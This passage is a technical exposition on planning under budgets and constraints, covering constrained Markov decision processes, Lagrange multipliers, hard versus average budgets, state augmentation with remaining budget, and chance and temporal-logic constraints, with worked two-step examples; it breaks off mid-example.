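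The robot's position on the floor does not determine z. To reach (1, 1) with any chosen total h, the robot can drive to y = h, go east, and then drive to y = 1. Le Donne proves the corresponding result for a coordinate that records the area swept out by a path, showing that an allowed path joins any two points in the three-dimensional space.

Unlike this one, most real budgets cannot be refilled at will. Kumar and Vladimirsky (2009), in *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control*, add the remaining budget to the state of a moving vehicle, an idea they trace to Isaacs's work on differential games. Their basic theory assumes that the vehicle can move in every direction. *Optimal control with reset-renewable resources* (2011) notes that this assumption fails in the enlarged space, because the vehicle cannot move towards a larger remaining budget. The Chow–Rashevskii argument also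 fails, because the vehicle cannot regain its fuel by retracing its path.

However, the one-way movement makes the computation easier. The best plan with a given amount of fuel depends only on plans with less fuel, so Kumar and Vladimirsky can work upwards from an empty tank in a single sweep. Their test problems include planning a flight with limited fuel that minimises the risk of meeting a storm.

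### The shortest route within a budget

The classical *isoperimetric problem* asks for the largest area that a curve of fixed length can enclose. Mathematicians now call any constraint on an integral along a path an isoperimetric constraint, and a budget on ∫ y dx is one. The usual method replaces the constraint with a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier. If the robot wants the shortest route within its budget, it minimises

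length + λ ∫ y dx

and then adjusts λ until the route costs what the budget allows. For a fixed λ, the calculus of variations gives a route whose curvature is λ everywhere, which is an arc of a circle with radius 1/λ. Le Donne reaches the same shape from the coordinate that records area: seen from above, the shortest paths are circular arcs or straight lines.

With a budget of 0.5, the robot can take the diagonal, whose length is about 1.414. With a budget of 0.4, it has to follow an arc below the diagonal with a radius of about 2.42, which lengthens the route to about 1.435. At this budget, the route lengthens at a rate of 1/2.42, or about 0.41, per unit of budget removed, so cutting the budget by another 0.01 would add about 0.004.

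The extra distance needed to save a unit of budget stays constant along the route because neither the length of the next step nor the budget it uses depends on z. If it varied, the robot could shorten the route, for the same total budget, by shifting savings to the parts where they take less extra distance. The extra distance per unit may have to change if the limit can bind partway, as a balance limit can.

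Suitable multipliers give only a candidate for the best route. *A partial solution of the isoperimetric problem for the Heisenberg group* describes the standard procedure, which is to find constant multipliers for which the candidate meets all the constraints, and then prove separately that it is a minimum.

Sometimes no price works. Suppose a vehicle can choose between three routes:

| Route | Hours | Litres of fuel |
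|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 10 |
| Middle | 2.5 | 5 |
| Slow | 3 | 2 |

With 6 litres in the tank, the middle route is best. But it beats the fast route only if a litre is worth at least 0.3 hours, and it beats the slow route only if a litre is worth at most about 0.17 hours, so no single value per litre selects it. Kumar and Vladimirsky explain that, in general, weighted sums find only the convex part of the trade-off between two objectives. Their method, which tracks the remaining budget, also finds the rest.

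### Caps on how fast a control may change

Engineers often limit how much a control may change from one step to the next, for example to reduce wear on a motor. The limit is path-dependent if the state leaves out the last control setting, but that setting is all a check has to remember. Ladnik (2026), in *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization*, stores it in an enlarged state (xₜ, uₜ₋₁), where x is the original state and u the control. If u must stay between u_min and u_max and may change by at most Δ in either direction, the next setting must satisfy

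max(u_min, uₜ₋₁ − Δ) ≤ uₜ ≤ min(u_max, uₜ₋₁ + Δ)

If a motor has settings from 0 to 100 and can change by at most 10 per step, it can move from 95 to any setting between 85 and 100. A penalty on high settings would not limit the change per step, because it would discourage a steady 90 as much as a sudden jump to 90.

Another way to store the setting is to make it a state variable and use its rate of change as the new control. *Sensitivity-Based Tube NMPC for Cooperative Aerial Structures Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) does this for a structure with two flying vehicles. Four of the model's twelve state variables are the vehicles' thrusts and torques, and the controller chooses how quickly each one changes. The rate cap then becomes an ordinary per-step limit on the control.

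These caps can also make a system harder to keep safe. Suppose the motor's setting is the distance a cart travels per step. A cart moving at 100 needs ten steps to stop, and it covers 90 + 80 + … + 10 = 450 units while braking. If a wall is 300 units ahead, the cart will hit it even though every change of setting obeys the cap, so the controller has to start braking earlier.

Dey, Dhar and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive MPC for Constrained Trajectory Tracking of Uncertain LTI System*, study a related difficulty in model predictive control, where a controller makes a short plan, carries out its first step and then plans again. The caps tie successive settings together, so the allowed settings change over time, and the usual proofs that a workable plan now guarantees another at the next step no longer apply. Dey and colleagues prove such a guarantee for their own controller, which handles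 linear systems with uncertain parameters. They also note that the caps slow a system's response to disturbances and to changes in its target.

### What a rate limit leaves reachable

A cap on speed does not reduce the set of places that a wheeled robot can eventually reach. Jean notes that any allowed path remains allowed at a different speed, so halving the top speed at most doubles the travel time. He defines the distance between two points as the least time needed to travel between them when the size of the control is capped at 1. *A Global Steering Method for Nonholonomic Systems* (2012) similarly notes that the Chow–Rashevskii theorem doesn't require unlimited controls, as long as the available controls, or mixtures of them, include small movements in every direction.

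A limit on the number of actions in a given period works in much the same way. If an agent's surroundings stay the same while it waits, it can carry out any sequence of permitted actions by adding pauses. Under a limit of ten messages in any ten minutes, an agent can still send 1,000 messages, but doing so takes more than sixteen hours.

This argument fails when waiting has consequences. An offer may expire before the agent can act on it, and a moving cart cannot stop instantly in front of a wall. With a deadline, a rate limit also restricts where the agent can go, because an agent with a top speed of 1 and T seconds left can travel at most T units.

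A cumulative budget can confine an agent even without a deadline. If every unit of distance uses at least m of the budget, an agent with budget B can never get further than B/m from its starting point. Under the message limit alone, the office agent could send 1,440 messages a day, or more than half a million a year. But someone who checked its log every hour would find at most 60 new messages each time, and could stop the agent before it sent more.

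## Proofs about optimal plans: budgets kept on average and budgets kept on every run

If a budget only has to hold on average, an agent can plan optimally without tracking what it has spent. If the budget has to hold on every run, the agent generally needs to know the current state and the running total, but nothing else about its history. A two-step problem shows the difference.

At each step, the agent either acts or idles. Acting earns 1 and costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently at each step. Idling earns nothing and costs nothing. The budget is 1.

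| Plan | Average reward | Average cost | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act twice | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| Act, then toss a coin to decide whether to act again | 1.5 | 0.75 | 12.5% |
| Act once | 1 | 0.5 | None |
| Act, then act again only if the first action was free | 1.5 | 0.75 | None |

Under an average budget, acting twice is best, although the agent overspends whenever both actions cost 1. If the budget must hold on every run, an agent that ignores past costs can act only once, because any chance of acting at both steps brings some chance of spending 2. An agent that tracks its total spending can act at the first step, then act again if it still has its whole budget. It earns 1.5 on average and never overspends. No safe plan earns more, since the agent must idle after a first action that costs 1.

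A plan that decides by coin toss and one that decides by checking the first bill have the same average reward and average cost, but only the second stays within budget on every run.

### Planning with visit frequencies

The standard way to solve a constrained MDP is to search for visit frequencies instead of searching for a policy directly. Let dₜ(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) uses the technical name for the full set of these numbers, an *occupation measure*. If c(s, a) is the average cost of an action, then

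E[total reward] = Σ dₜ(s, a) r(s, a) and E[total cost] = Σ dₜ(s, a) c(s, a)

where the sums run over all steps, states and actions. The frequencies cannot be negative, and those for the first step must match the starting distribution. After that, the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there:

Σ over a′ of dₜ₊₁(s′, a′) = Σ over s and a of dₜ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

All these conditions are linear in d, so finding the best frequencies is a *linear program*, which standard software solves efficiently. A budget adds one linear inequality, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, citing Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

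The two-step problem has only one state, so its program has two unknowns, the probabilities x₁ and x₂ of acting at each step:

maximise x₁ + x₂ subject to (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ B, with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1

With B = 1, the solution is to act twice. With B = 0.75, every solution has x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, for example x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. A Markov policy that makes a fixed choice at each step earns 0, 1 or 2 on average, so the agent has to randomise to earn 1.5.

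To turn frequencies into a policy, the planner divides the frequency of each action by the total for its state:

π(a | s, t) = dₜ(s, a) / Σ over a′ of dₜ(s, a′)

*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the version of this formula for endless, discounted runs. If the total for a state is zero, the agent never visits it, so the choice of action there doesn't matter.

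The same formula shows why an agent with an average budget can ignore its history. Applying the formula to the visit frequencies of any history-dependent policy gives a Markov policy that starts with the same distribution over states. Whenever the two policies have the same distribution over states at some step, the formula gives them the same distribution over states and actions. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the distributions also match at the next step. The two policies therefore have the same visit frequencies at every step, and so the same average reward and cost.

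*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the discounted form of this result, also due to Altman. With finitely many states and actions, the achievable frequencies form a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape like a polygon but usually with more dimensions. Every point in it comes from a policy that depends only on the state.

The formula turns the plan that checks the first bill into the coin toss. The original plan always acts at the first step and acts at the second in half of all runs, so the Markov version does the same. But the Markov version's second action no longer depends on the first bill, and that dependence prevented overspending in the original plan.

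Optimal plans under average budgets need little randomisation. A linear program of this kind has a best solution at a corner of the polytope, where the number of positive frequencies is at most the number of equations plus the number of budgets. The equations account for one action per state, and each budget can add one more action in total. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K limits on long-run average costs never has to randomise in more than K states, provided that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* similarly proves that, with M limits on discounted costs, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomisation.

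### Replacing the budget with a price

A planner can also charge the agent a price λ for each unit of cost, as in the shortest-route problem of the previous section. The *Lagrangian* of a policy is its average reward minus the charge for any average spending above the budget:

L(π, λ) = E[total reward] − λ(E[total cost] − B)

For a fixed λ, maximising L means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L. No policy within the budget can collect more reward than g(λ), because the last term of L can only add to such a policy's reward. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound, and the planner looks for the λ with the lowest bound.

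For average budgets, the lowest bound equals the best achievable reward. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proves this equality for two classes of problems with total expected costs, even when there are infinitely many states. In the finite case, the equality follows from the theory of linear programs.

With B = 0.75 in the two-step problem, each action is worth 1 − λ/2 after the charge, so

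g(λ) = 0.75λ + 2 max(0, 1 − λ/2)

This falls from 2 at λ = 0 to 1.5 at λ = 2 and then rises again. The tightest bound is therefore 1.5, the same value that the linear program found.

A planner can also limit its search for the optimal Lagrange multiplier, λ*. If some policy has an expected reward of v and leaves an average of ξ of the budget unused, then the best achievable reward V* is at least v + λ*ξ, so λ* is at most (V* − v)/ξ. Idling gets no reward and leaves 0.75 unused, so λ* is at most 1.5/0.75 = 2.

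Randomisation explains why prices work here but could not select the middle route for the driver with 6 litres of fuel in the previous section. If the limit is only an average, the driver can toss a coin to choose between the fast and slow routes. This averages 2 hours and 6 litres, which is half an hour faster than the middle route. With fuel priced at 0.25 hours per litre, the fast and slow routes each total 3.5 hours, while the middle route totals 3.75. But with a real 6-litre tank, the driver would run out of fuel on half the trips.

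Even with the optimal Lagrange multiplier, a policy that maximises the Lagrangian can break the budget. In the two-step problem, a multiplier of 2 makes acting worth exactly zero, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian, including acting twice, which breaks the average budget of 0.75. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the optimal policies are always among those that maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. They also point out that a problem with a fixed multiplier always has a deterministic solution, whereas a constrained problem may need a randomised one. When it does, more than one policy must maximise the Lagrangian.

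### Why an average budget cannot stand in for a hard one

In the two-step problem, a safe agent that ignores past costs earns two thirds of what it could. McMahan and Zhu prove that such an agent can lose much more. In their example, the first step costs either nothing or the entire budget B, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can spend B to earn x. An agent that knows the first cost can safely earn x in the half of its runs where that cost is zero, but one that doesn't know it must always decline and earns nothing, however large x is.

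With an average budget of B, the best plan in that example accepts the second purchase half the time and spends 2B in a quarter of runs. The overspending can be much worse for the same average. Suppose the first bill is 50B in one run out of 100 and zero otherwise. Its average is still B/2, so the best plan is the same, but it spends 51B in some runs.

Lowering the average budget doesn't reliably prevent overspending. In McMahan and Zhu's example, the average budget must be B/2 to prevent all overspending, and the agent then never earns anything. In the two-step problem with an average budget of 0.5, acting once is optimal, but so is acting with probability one half at each step, which overspends in one run out of 16.

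A small change in the budget can also have a much larger effect when the budget is hard. If the budget in the two-step problem falls from 1 to 0.99, the best plan's reward drops from 2 to 1.98 under an average budget. Under a hard budget, it drops from 1.5 to zero, because the agent can no longer take an action that might cost 1. McMahan and Zhu prove that the value of a hard-budget problem can jump in this way when costs or budgets change slightly. They conclude that standard methods such as the linear program will not work on the original states.

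### Binary damage

The two-step problem is an example of Castellano and colleagues' damage budgets, in which each step does one unit of damage or none. They prove in two parts that adding the remaining allowance to the state gives the agent enough memory.

They first match each history in the original problem with one in the enlarged problem. The damage at each step determines the remaining allowances, and vice versa. Every history-dependent policy in one problem therefore has a counterpart in the other, with the same probability for each run and the same reward.

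They then define a failure signal that is 1 if damage occurs when the allowance is already zero, and 0 otherwise. A policy is safe if this signal is never 1. Since the signal is never negative, this is equivalent to its expected total being zero. The hard budget on damage is now an average budget of zero on failures, so the result about average budgets applies. The agent needs only the enlarged state, which includes the remaining allowance.

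Castellano and colleagues compare the two kinds of budget in their left-or-right example, where each move left earns a reward of 1. With an average limit of five units of damage, the best policy that depends only on the original state goes left with probability 5/6 on every visit. It exceeds five units in (5/6)⁶, or about a third, of its runs. With a hard limit of five, the agent goes left five times and then right. Both policies earn 5 on average, so the hard limit doesn't reduce the reward here, although it reduces it from 2 to 1.5 in the two-step problem.

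The earlier formula for k*, the smallest allowance with which an action is safe, has more than one solution, because adding the same number to every value in a solution gives another. Castellano and colleagues prove that starting with zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly leads to the correct solution. A solution with larger values would forbid safe actions. k* depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are.

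### Listing the totals an agent can reach

McMahan and Zhu allow costs of any size, including negative ones. Adding every conceivable total to the state would make the problem infinite, so they work forwards from the start and list only the pairs of state and total that a cautious agent could reach:

1. Begin with the starting state and a total of zero.
2. For each pair on the list, permit an action only if its highest possible cost would keep the total within B.
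3. For each permitted action, add every pair of next state and new total that could follow.
4. Repeat until the last step.

With finitely many states, actions and costs, this produces a finite list for each step. In the two-step problem, both actions are permitted at the first step, so the total before the second step is 0 or 1. Acting at the second step is permitted only if that total is 0, so a total of 2 never appears.

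The planner then works backwards through the list and finds the best permitted action for each pair:

| Position | Permitted actions | Best action | Expected reward from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, total 0 | Act or idle | Act | 1 |
| Step 2, total 1 | Idle | Idle | 0 |
| Step 1, total 0 | Act or idle | Act | 1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 |

Some pairs on the list may be dead ends, like the corridor of unavoidable damage described earlier. The forward pass doesn't detect them, because it checks only the next cost. The backward pass gives a value of minus infinity to any pair from which the agent cannot be sure of finishing within budget, so the planner avoids actions that might lead there. If the starting pair has that value, no safe policy exists. There are no dead ends when a zero-cost action is always available, as in the two-step problem.

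McMahan and Zhu prove that the resulting plan is as good as any safe plan that uses the full history. They compare the best value for a pair on the list with the best value a safe agent could achieve after any cautious history ending in that pair.

The first half of the proof works backwards from the end, where both values are zero. At any earlier step, a safe policy cannot give positive probability to an action that might overspend. Its value is therefore a weighted average of the values of permitted actions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The plan from the list is therefore at least as good as any safe history-dependent one.

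The second half of the proof goes forwards. An agent that takes only permitted actions moves from one pair on the list to another, and no total on the list exceeds B. The agent can therefore carry out the plan in the original problem without ever exceeding the budget, using only a record of its running total.

The plan needs no randomisation, because the agent can take the single best action at each pair. More generally, McMahan and Zhu show how to remove randomisation from any safe policy. After each history, the agent takes the best of the actions that the policy might have chosen. Every run that remains possible was also possible under the original policy, so it is within budget, and the average reward is at least as high. The same change can push a policy over an average budget. If the agent with B = 0.75 always acts at the second step instead of tossing a coin, its average cost rises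 to 1.

An agent may also have both kinds of budget. Once the running total is in the state, a planner can reuse the linear program, restricted to the permitted actions. Suppose the two-step agent must never spend more than 1 and must spend at most 0.6 on average. It can act first and, if that was free, act again with probability 0.4. On average, this earns 1.2 and spends exactly 0.6.

The list can be very long when prices vary widely, as in the earlier example of doubling prices. Finding the best plan is computationally hard in general.

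### Refunds

With refunds, a cap on the final total is different from a cap at every moment, as in the earlier example of the car and its filling stations. Suppose the two-step agent gets a third step, in which it can collect a refund of 1 or do nothing.

With a cap of 1 on the final total, the agent can safely act twice and earns 2 on average. If both actions cost 1, the refund brings its total back from 2 to 1. With a cap of 1 at every moment, it must not risk reaching 2 before the refund arrives, so it still earns only 1.5. The first cap works like an expense account settled at the end of the month, and the second works like a prepaid card.

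McMahan and Zhu's method covers both. To cap just the final total, the planner applies the budget only at the last step. In the example, the list then includes a total of 2 before the third step, and an agent with that total must collect the refund.

A budget with refunds requires more memory than one without. Refunds may still bring a total of 2 back within budget but not a total of 3, so the planner can no longer treat all totals above the budget as the same.

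The refund must also be certain. If it has even a one-in-a-million chance of failing, acting twice could leave the agent with a final total of 2, so under either cap the agent has to return to the plan that earns 1.5.

### Penalties for overspending

McMahan and Zhu's planner must know the highest possible cost of each action to decide which actions to permit. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the agent take any action and penalises it for exceeding the budget, so it only needs to observe each cost after it occurs. The method, whose name is short for "safety augmented", adds the remaining budget z to the state and applies to non-negative costs.

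They allow costs to be discounted by a factor γ per step. If z starts at the full budget, its update is

z′ = (z − cost)/γ

Dividing by γ converts the remaining budget into the units of the next step. Suppose the budget is 1, γ is 0.9 and the agent spends 0.5 at the first step. It has 0.5 left, but spending at the second step counts for only 0.9 as much, so it can spend up to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Without discounting, γ is 1 and z is the budget minus the running total.

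The agent aims to minimise a separate task cost, which measures how badly it does its job. The agent incurs this cost while z is at least zero, but once z is negative it incurs a penalty n at every step instead. Because costs are never negative, z then stays negative.

Sootla and colleagues prove three results, under mild conditions on the costs, actions and transitions:

- For any finite n, an agent can plan optimally using only the original state and z. The *Bellman equation* holds, which means that the best value at each point equals the best combination of the immediate cost and the discounted expected value of the next point. Ordinary reinforcement-learning methods rely on this equation.
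- As n increases, the optimal values rise towards those of the problem with an infinite penalty.
- If an optimal policy for the infinite penalty has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability one and is the best policy that does.

The budget enters only as the starting value of z, so a policy that works well for every z can also be used for agents with different budgets.

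The guarantee of staying within budget holds only for an infinite penalty, but a learning algorithm has to use a finite one. Suppose the two-step agent receives a single penalty of n at the end if it has exceeded the budget. If its first action used some of the budget, acting again earns 1 and has an even chance of incurring the penalty, so the expected value of acting again is 1 − n/2. The agent therefore acts again if n is below 2 and idles if n is above 2, in which case the penalty works as well as a ban. The less likely an overspend is, the larger the penalty has to be. If acting again had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the budget, n would have to be more than 1,000.

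When an agent can make the risk as small as it likes, no finite penalty may be large enough. Suppose that, after a costly first action, the agent can choose any probability q of overspending and earns √q for doing so. Its expected gain is √q − nq, which is highest at

q = 1/(4n²)

The agent accepts a risk of one in 400 when n = 10 and one in 40,000 when n = 100. The gain from taking the best risk is 1/(4n). As the second result requires, the agent's value therefore approaches that of a safe agent as n grows, but its policy is unsafe for every finite n. Subramani and colleagues' result about fixed penalties, described earlier, has the same cause. Sootla and colleagues say that a policy for a large n may approximate a safe one poorly in some settings.

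In Sootla and colleagues' definition, the penalty at each step depends on the budget left before that step's cost is deducted. Their theory assumes endless runs, in which the penalty always arrives eventually. If a run has a fixed end and no closing step, an agent that exceeds the budget in the final step receives no penalty.

### Carrying the price instead of the total

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also add a variable to the state, in their case the Lagrange multiplier λ. They study endless runs with requirements on long-run averages. In one example, an agent moves between a central place and two outer ones. From the centre it must go to one of the outer places, and from there it can stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer place and as much of the rest as possible in the centre.

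The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place. But no fixed rewards for visiting the outer places lead to this policy. If time in the centre is worth 1 and both outer rewards are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the centre, so the outer places can't both get more than a quarter. If one outer reward is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays there forever. If both are 1, every policy is equally good.

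Their solution is to keep changing λ while the agent is running. For a spending allowance of b per step, the rule is

λ′ = max(0, λ + η(average cost in the latest block − b))

where a block is a fixed number of steps and η controls how quickly the price responds. During training, the agent learns the best policy for each value of λ. Afterwards, the price rises when it spends more than its allowance and falls when it spends less, and the agent switches policies accordingly. In the example with three places, it alternates between always leaving an outer place and always staying there. Neither policy meets the requirements, but the alternation does.

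Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet their requirements with probability one. They also prove that the average reward is within ηM²/2 of the best possible, where M is the most any single step can deviate from its target. They assume that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, and that the averages within each block are unbiased estimates of the long-run ones.

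A guarantee that holds "with probability one" is much weaker here than it is for a hard budget. An agent could overspend by a million dollars in its first year, keep exactly to its allowance from then on, and still satisfy the guarantee, because a fixed excess doesn't change an average over infinite time.

If the multiplier λ starts at zero, the excess spending so far is at most λ/η times the block length. Halving η therefore doubles the excess that can build up before λ reaches a given level, but it also halves the possible loss of reward. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' simulation of the three places, blocks have ten steps and η is 0.5, so the agent has to fall 20 steps behind in an outer place before that place's reward rises from 0 to 1 and staying there becomes worthwhile.

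In the two-step problem, this method usually fails to keep a hard budget. Suppose the allowance is 0.5 per step, each step is a block and the price starts at zero. If the first action incurs a cost, the price rises to η/2, so acting again is worth 1 − η/4. If η is below 4, the agent therefore acts again, and it overspends in a quarter of all runs.

Sootla and colleagues argue that it is simpler to track the accumulated cost itself. Their argument is strong for a budget with a fixed total, because z directly shows how much of the budget remains, while the meaning of λ depends on η and the size of the rewards. An endless run with an allowance per step has no fixed total to count down from, so λ is more useful there.

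When each block is one step long, λ/η changes in the same way as the number of tokens missing from a token bucket. Both rise by the amount of budget each action uses, fall at the permitted rate and never go below zero. But an empty token bucket blocks the next action, whereas a large λ only makes it less attractive.

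## Limits that need a memory other than the running total

An agent with an average budget can plan optimally without remembering what it has spent. But partway through a run, the plan may require an action that nobody starting from that point would choose, as Haviv objected in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). Some of the limits people have proposed instead do require the agent to remember something, but often something other than the running total.

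### Plans that look wrong halfway

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through Haviv's example. An agent may spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states, on average over runs. From the starting state x, half of all runs lead to a region where the agent earns nothing and spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states. The other half lead to a state y, where the agent makes its only decision. Option a earns 10 dollars per step. Option b earns 20 dollars per step but puts the agent in bad states 10 per cent of the time.

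Choosing b gives an average of (20 + 10)/2 = 15 per cent, which is over the cap, so the agent has to choose a. But an agent that started at y would choose b, because 10 per cent is within the cap. The first agent gives up half its income because of a bad outcome it already knows it has avoided. This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any state the plan reaches.

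Chong and colleagues reply that the plan is still optimal at y, but for a stricter cap. To keep the average over all runs at 12.5 per cent, the runs through y may spend only 5 per cent of their time in bad states. This resembles a remaining budget, except that the cap is 7.5 points lower to offset runs that never reached y.

The adjustment can also go the other way. In another of their examples, a person wants to be broke at most 30 per cent of the time, and frugal living without a lottery win keeps the figure at 20 per cent. If the chance of winning is ε, the cap that applies after a win is

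0.3 + 0.1(1/ε − 1)

With a one in 100 chance of winning, this limit equals 10.2, or 1,020 per cent of the time, so it forbids nothing. The best plan is then to squander the winnings, because a win is so rare that what follows it barely affects the average.

Haviv's remedy caps the long-run share of bad states in every run, with probability one. This rules out squandering and needs hardly any memory. Ross and Varadarajan proved in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* that if any policy meets such a limit, some *stationary* policy, which depends only on the current state and not on the time, comes as close as desired to the best reward. But in Haviv's example no policy meets the limit, because half of all runs end in the region where that share is 20 per cent.

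Chong and colleagues suggest applying the cap only where the agent's decisions make a difference. The calculation then excludes the region with 20 per cent, and the agent at y chooses b. Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose of the cap. If a company runs thousands of these agents and every bad state releases some pollution, the relevant figure is the average across all of them, which is now 15 per cent. If the cap protects whoever is affected by one run, it doesn't matter whether other runs were lucky.

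### Limits on what is still to come

Gan and Mandal's subprocess constraint caps the expected future cost after every history that can occur. It would stop the lottery winner from squandering, because the expected cost from that point on would exceed the cap. But it cannot help the agent at y, because it keeps the restrictions that hold at the start and only adds more.

Their smallest example shows what the agent has to remember. A run begins in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and moves to s₃, whatever the agent does. At s₃, action b earns 1 and costs 1, while action a earns and costs nothing. Then the run ends. The expected future cost must be at most 0 from s₁, and at most 1 from s₂ and s₃.

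A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities at s₃ whether the run began in s₁ or s₂. Choosing b there with any positive probability raises the expected future cost from s₁ above zero, so the policy must always choose a and earns nothing. An agent that remembers where it began can choose a after s₁ and b after s₂. It earns 1 in half of its runs, one step after the start, so its expected discounted return is γ/2.

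The agent has to remember which limit it came under earlier. Every run reaches s₃ at the same time and with a running total of zero, so neither a clock nor the total would help.

Restricting the agent to stationary policies also makes planning harder. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. The problem remains NP-hard even if the policy may slightly exceed the limits.

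The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle asks for true-or-false values for a list of variables that satisfy every clause in a formula, where a clause might be "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₄ is false". In the planning problem:

1. Chance selects a clause, and the agent picks one of its three conditions.
2. If the condition requires a variable to be true, the agent immediately receives a reward and an equal cost that uses up its whole allowance. At the variable's own state, it must then choose the free action, "true".
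3. If the condition requires the variable to be false, the agent receives nothing until it reaches the variable's state, where it has to choose "false" to earn the same discounted amount.

A stationary policy must apply the same rule in a variable's state whichever clause the agent came from, so to collect the full reward from every clause, it has to find values that satisfy all the clauses at once. An agent with a memory can avoid this problem by choosing "true" when it came from a clause that required the variable to be true and "false" otherwise, even if those choices contradict each other between runs.

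### Remembering a target

The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of a run, so a planner cannot list an action for each one. Gan and Mandal avoid the need for such a list with *value-set iteration*. For every state, they compute the set of pairs (future reward, future cost) that some policy can achieve from there while respecting all the limits.

The computation starts with a square that contains every conceivable pair and repeatedly removes those that cannot occur. A pair v survives at state s if its cost part is at most θ(s) and if the planner can find action probabilities π(a) and follow-up pairs w(a, s′), each still in the set for its own state s′, such that

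v = Σ over a of π(a) × [(r(s, a), c(s, a)) + γ Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) w(a, s′)]

The sets can only shrink, and they converge to the true ones. The planner then picks the pair with the highest reward at the starting state and gives it to the agent as a target. At each step, the agent splits its target according to the equation, draws an action from π, sees the next state s′ and adopts w(a, s′) as its new target. The agent has to remember only its current target, regardless of how long the run is.

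In the example, the achievable pairs at s₃ are (q, q) for every q between 0 and 1, where q is the probability of choosing b. At s₁ only (0, 0) is allowed, because the cost must be zero. At s₂ the best pair is (γ, γ). The agent therefore arrives at s₃ with the target (0, 0) if it came from s₁ or (1, 1) if it came from s₂, and the target determines its action.

Gan and Mandal round the pairs to a grid to guarantee that the computation finishes. The resulting policy earns within ε of the best possible reward and exceeds each limit by at most δ. For a fixed γ, the computing time is polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ. The grid can still be large. With γ = 0.9 and ε and δ both at 0.1, it has about 16 million points for each state. Their software searches for the corners of the sets instead of checking every point, and it converged in 37 rounds on a problem with four states and five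 actions. Each additional kind of cost adds a dimension to the grid, so an agent with separate limits on money, messages and energy would need four dimensions.

### Ever leaving the safe set

A delivery robot may have to reach its target without hitting anything in at least 60 per cent of runs. Control engineers call a limit of this form a *joint chance constraint*:

P(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ are all safe) ≥ α

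Suppose an agent must stay in the safe set for a whole run with probability at least α. Enforcing this limit requires a yes-or-no variable in the state that records whether the agent has ever left the set. The limit then becomes an average budget of 1 − α switches to "yes" per run. An average budget on unsafe steps would not express the same limit, because a run with ten unsafe steps would count ten times as much as a run with one. If the failure is permanent, as when a robot has crashed, the ordinary state already contains the information.

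With the switch, the constraint gives the agent no further reason to be careful once a run has failed, and a failed run may have a low cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-step example. Doing nothing has zero cost and always fails, while trying has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If 25 per cent of runs must succeed, the policy with the lowest expected cost tosses a coin to decide whether to try, so it does nothing in half of all runs.

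Their alternative counts only the costs of successful runs. Trying every time is then as good as tossing the coin, and a second optimisation picks the safest of the optimal policies, which succeeds in 50 per cent of runs. The agent may also leave high-cost successes out of the count, as long as enough lower-cost ones remain to reach α. If every success had to count, the agent could reduce the counted cost by crashing whenever a run's cost became high.

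This version also requires the running total, because whether a run counts depends on its total cost so far. Schmid and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that had 15 steps to reach a target and incurred a cost for its speed. Their grid had 2,500 positions for the robot, and tracking 225 cost levels at each position raised the number of states to 562,500.

They compared the two approaches in four environments with a required success rate of 60 per cent, using 1,000 simulated runs for each policy. Under the usual formulation, many robots stayed near the start. In the environment with round obstacles, the average cost was 0.73 for failed runs and 9.21 for successful ones. Under the alternative, robots failed while attempting short cuts, which raised the average cost of failed runs to 4.10, but the average for successful runs fell to 7.04. Across the four environments, the average cost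 of successful runs fell by between 1 and 24 per cent, while the average over all runs rose. The alternative describes the goal better when a failure makes any savings irrelevant, as fuel savings are when an aircraft crashes. The usual formulation makes sense for an office that is sometimes three degrees too warm, because the money saved during violations is real.

### Rules about order

Some goals and limits concern the order of events, such as "visit A and then B". Engineers write them in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about when events happen. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, maximise the probability of satisfying one such formula while keeping the probability of satisfying another above a threshold τ. They restrict both to formulas that an agent can satisfy in a finite time and that no later event can undo.

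Their example has two possible starting points with equal probability. The agent wants to reach a goal, and at least 90 per cent of runs must visit a checkpoint:

- From the first starting point, action u leads to the goal, where the run stays forever. Action v reaches a checkpoint with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. After the checkpoint, the agent returns to the start.
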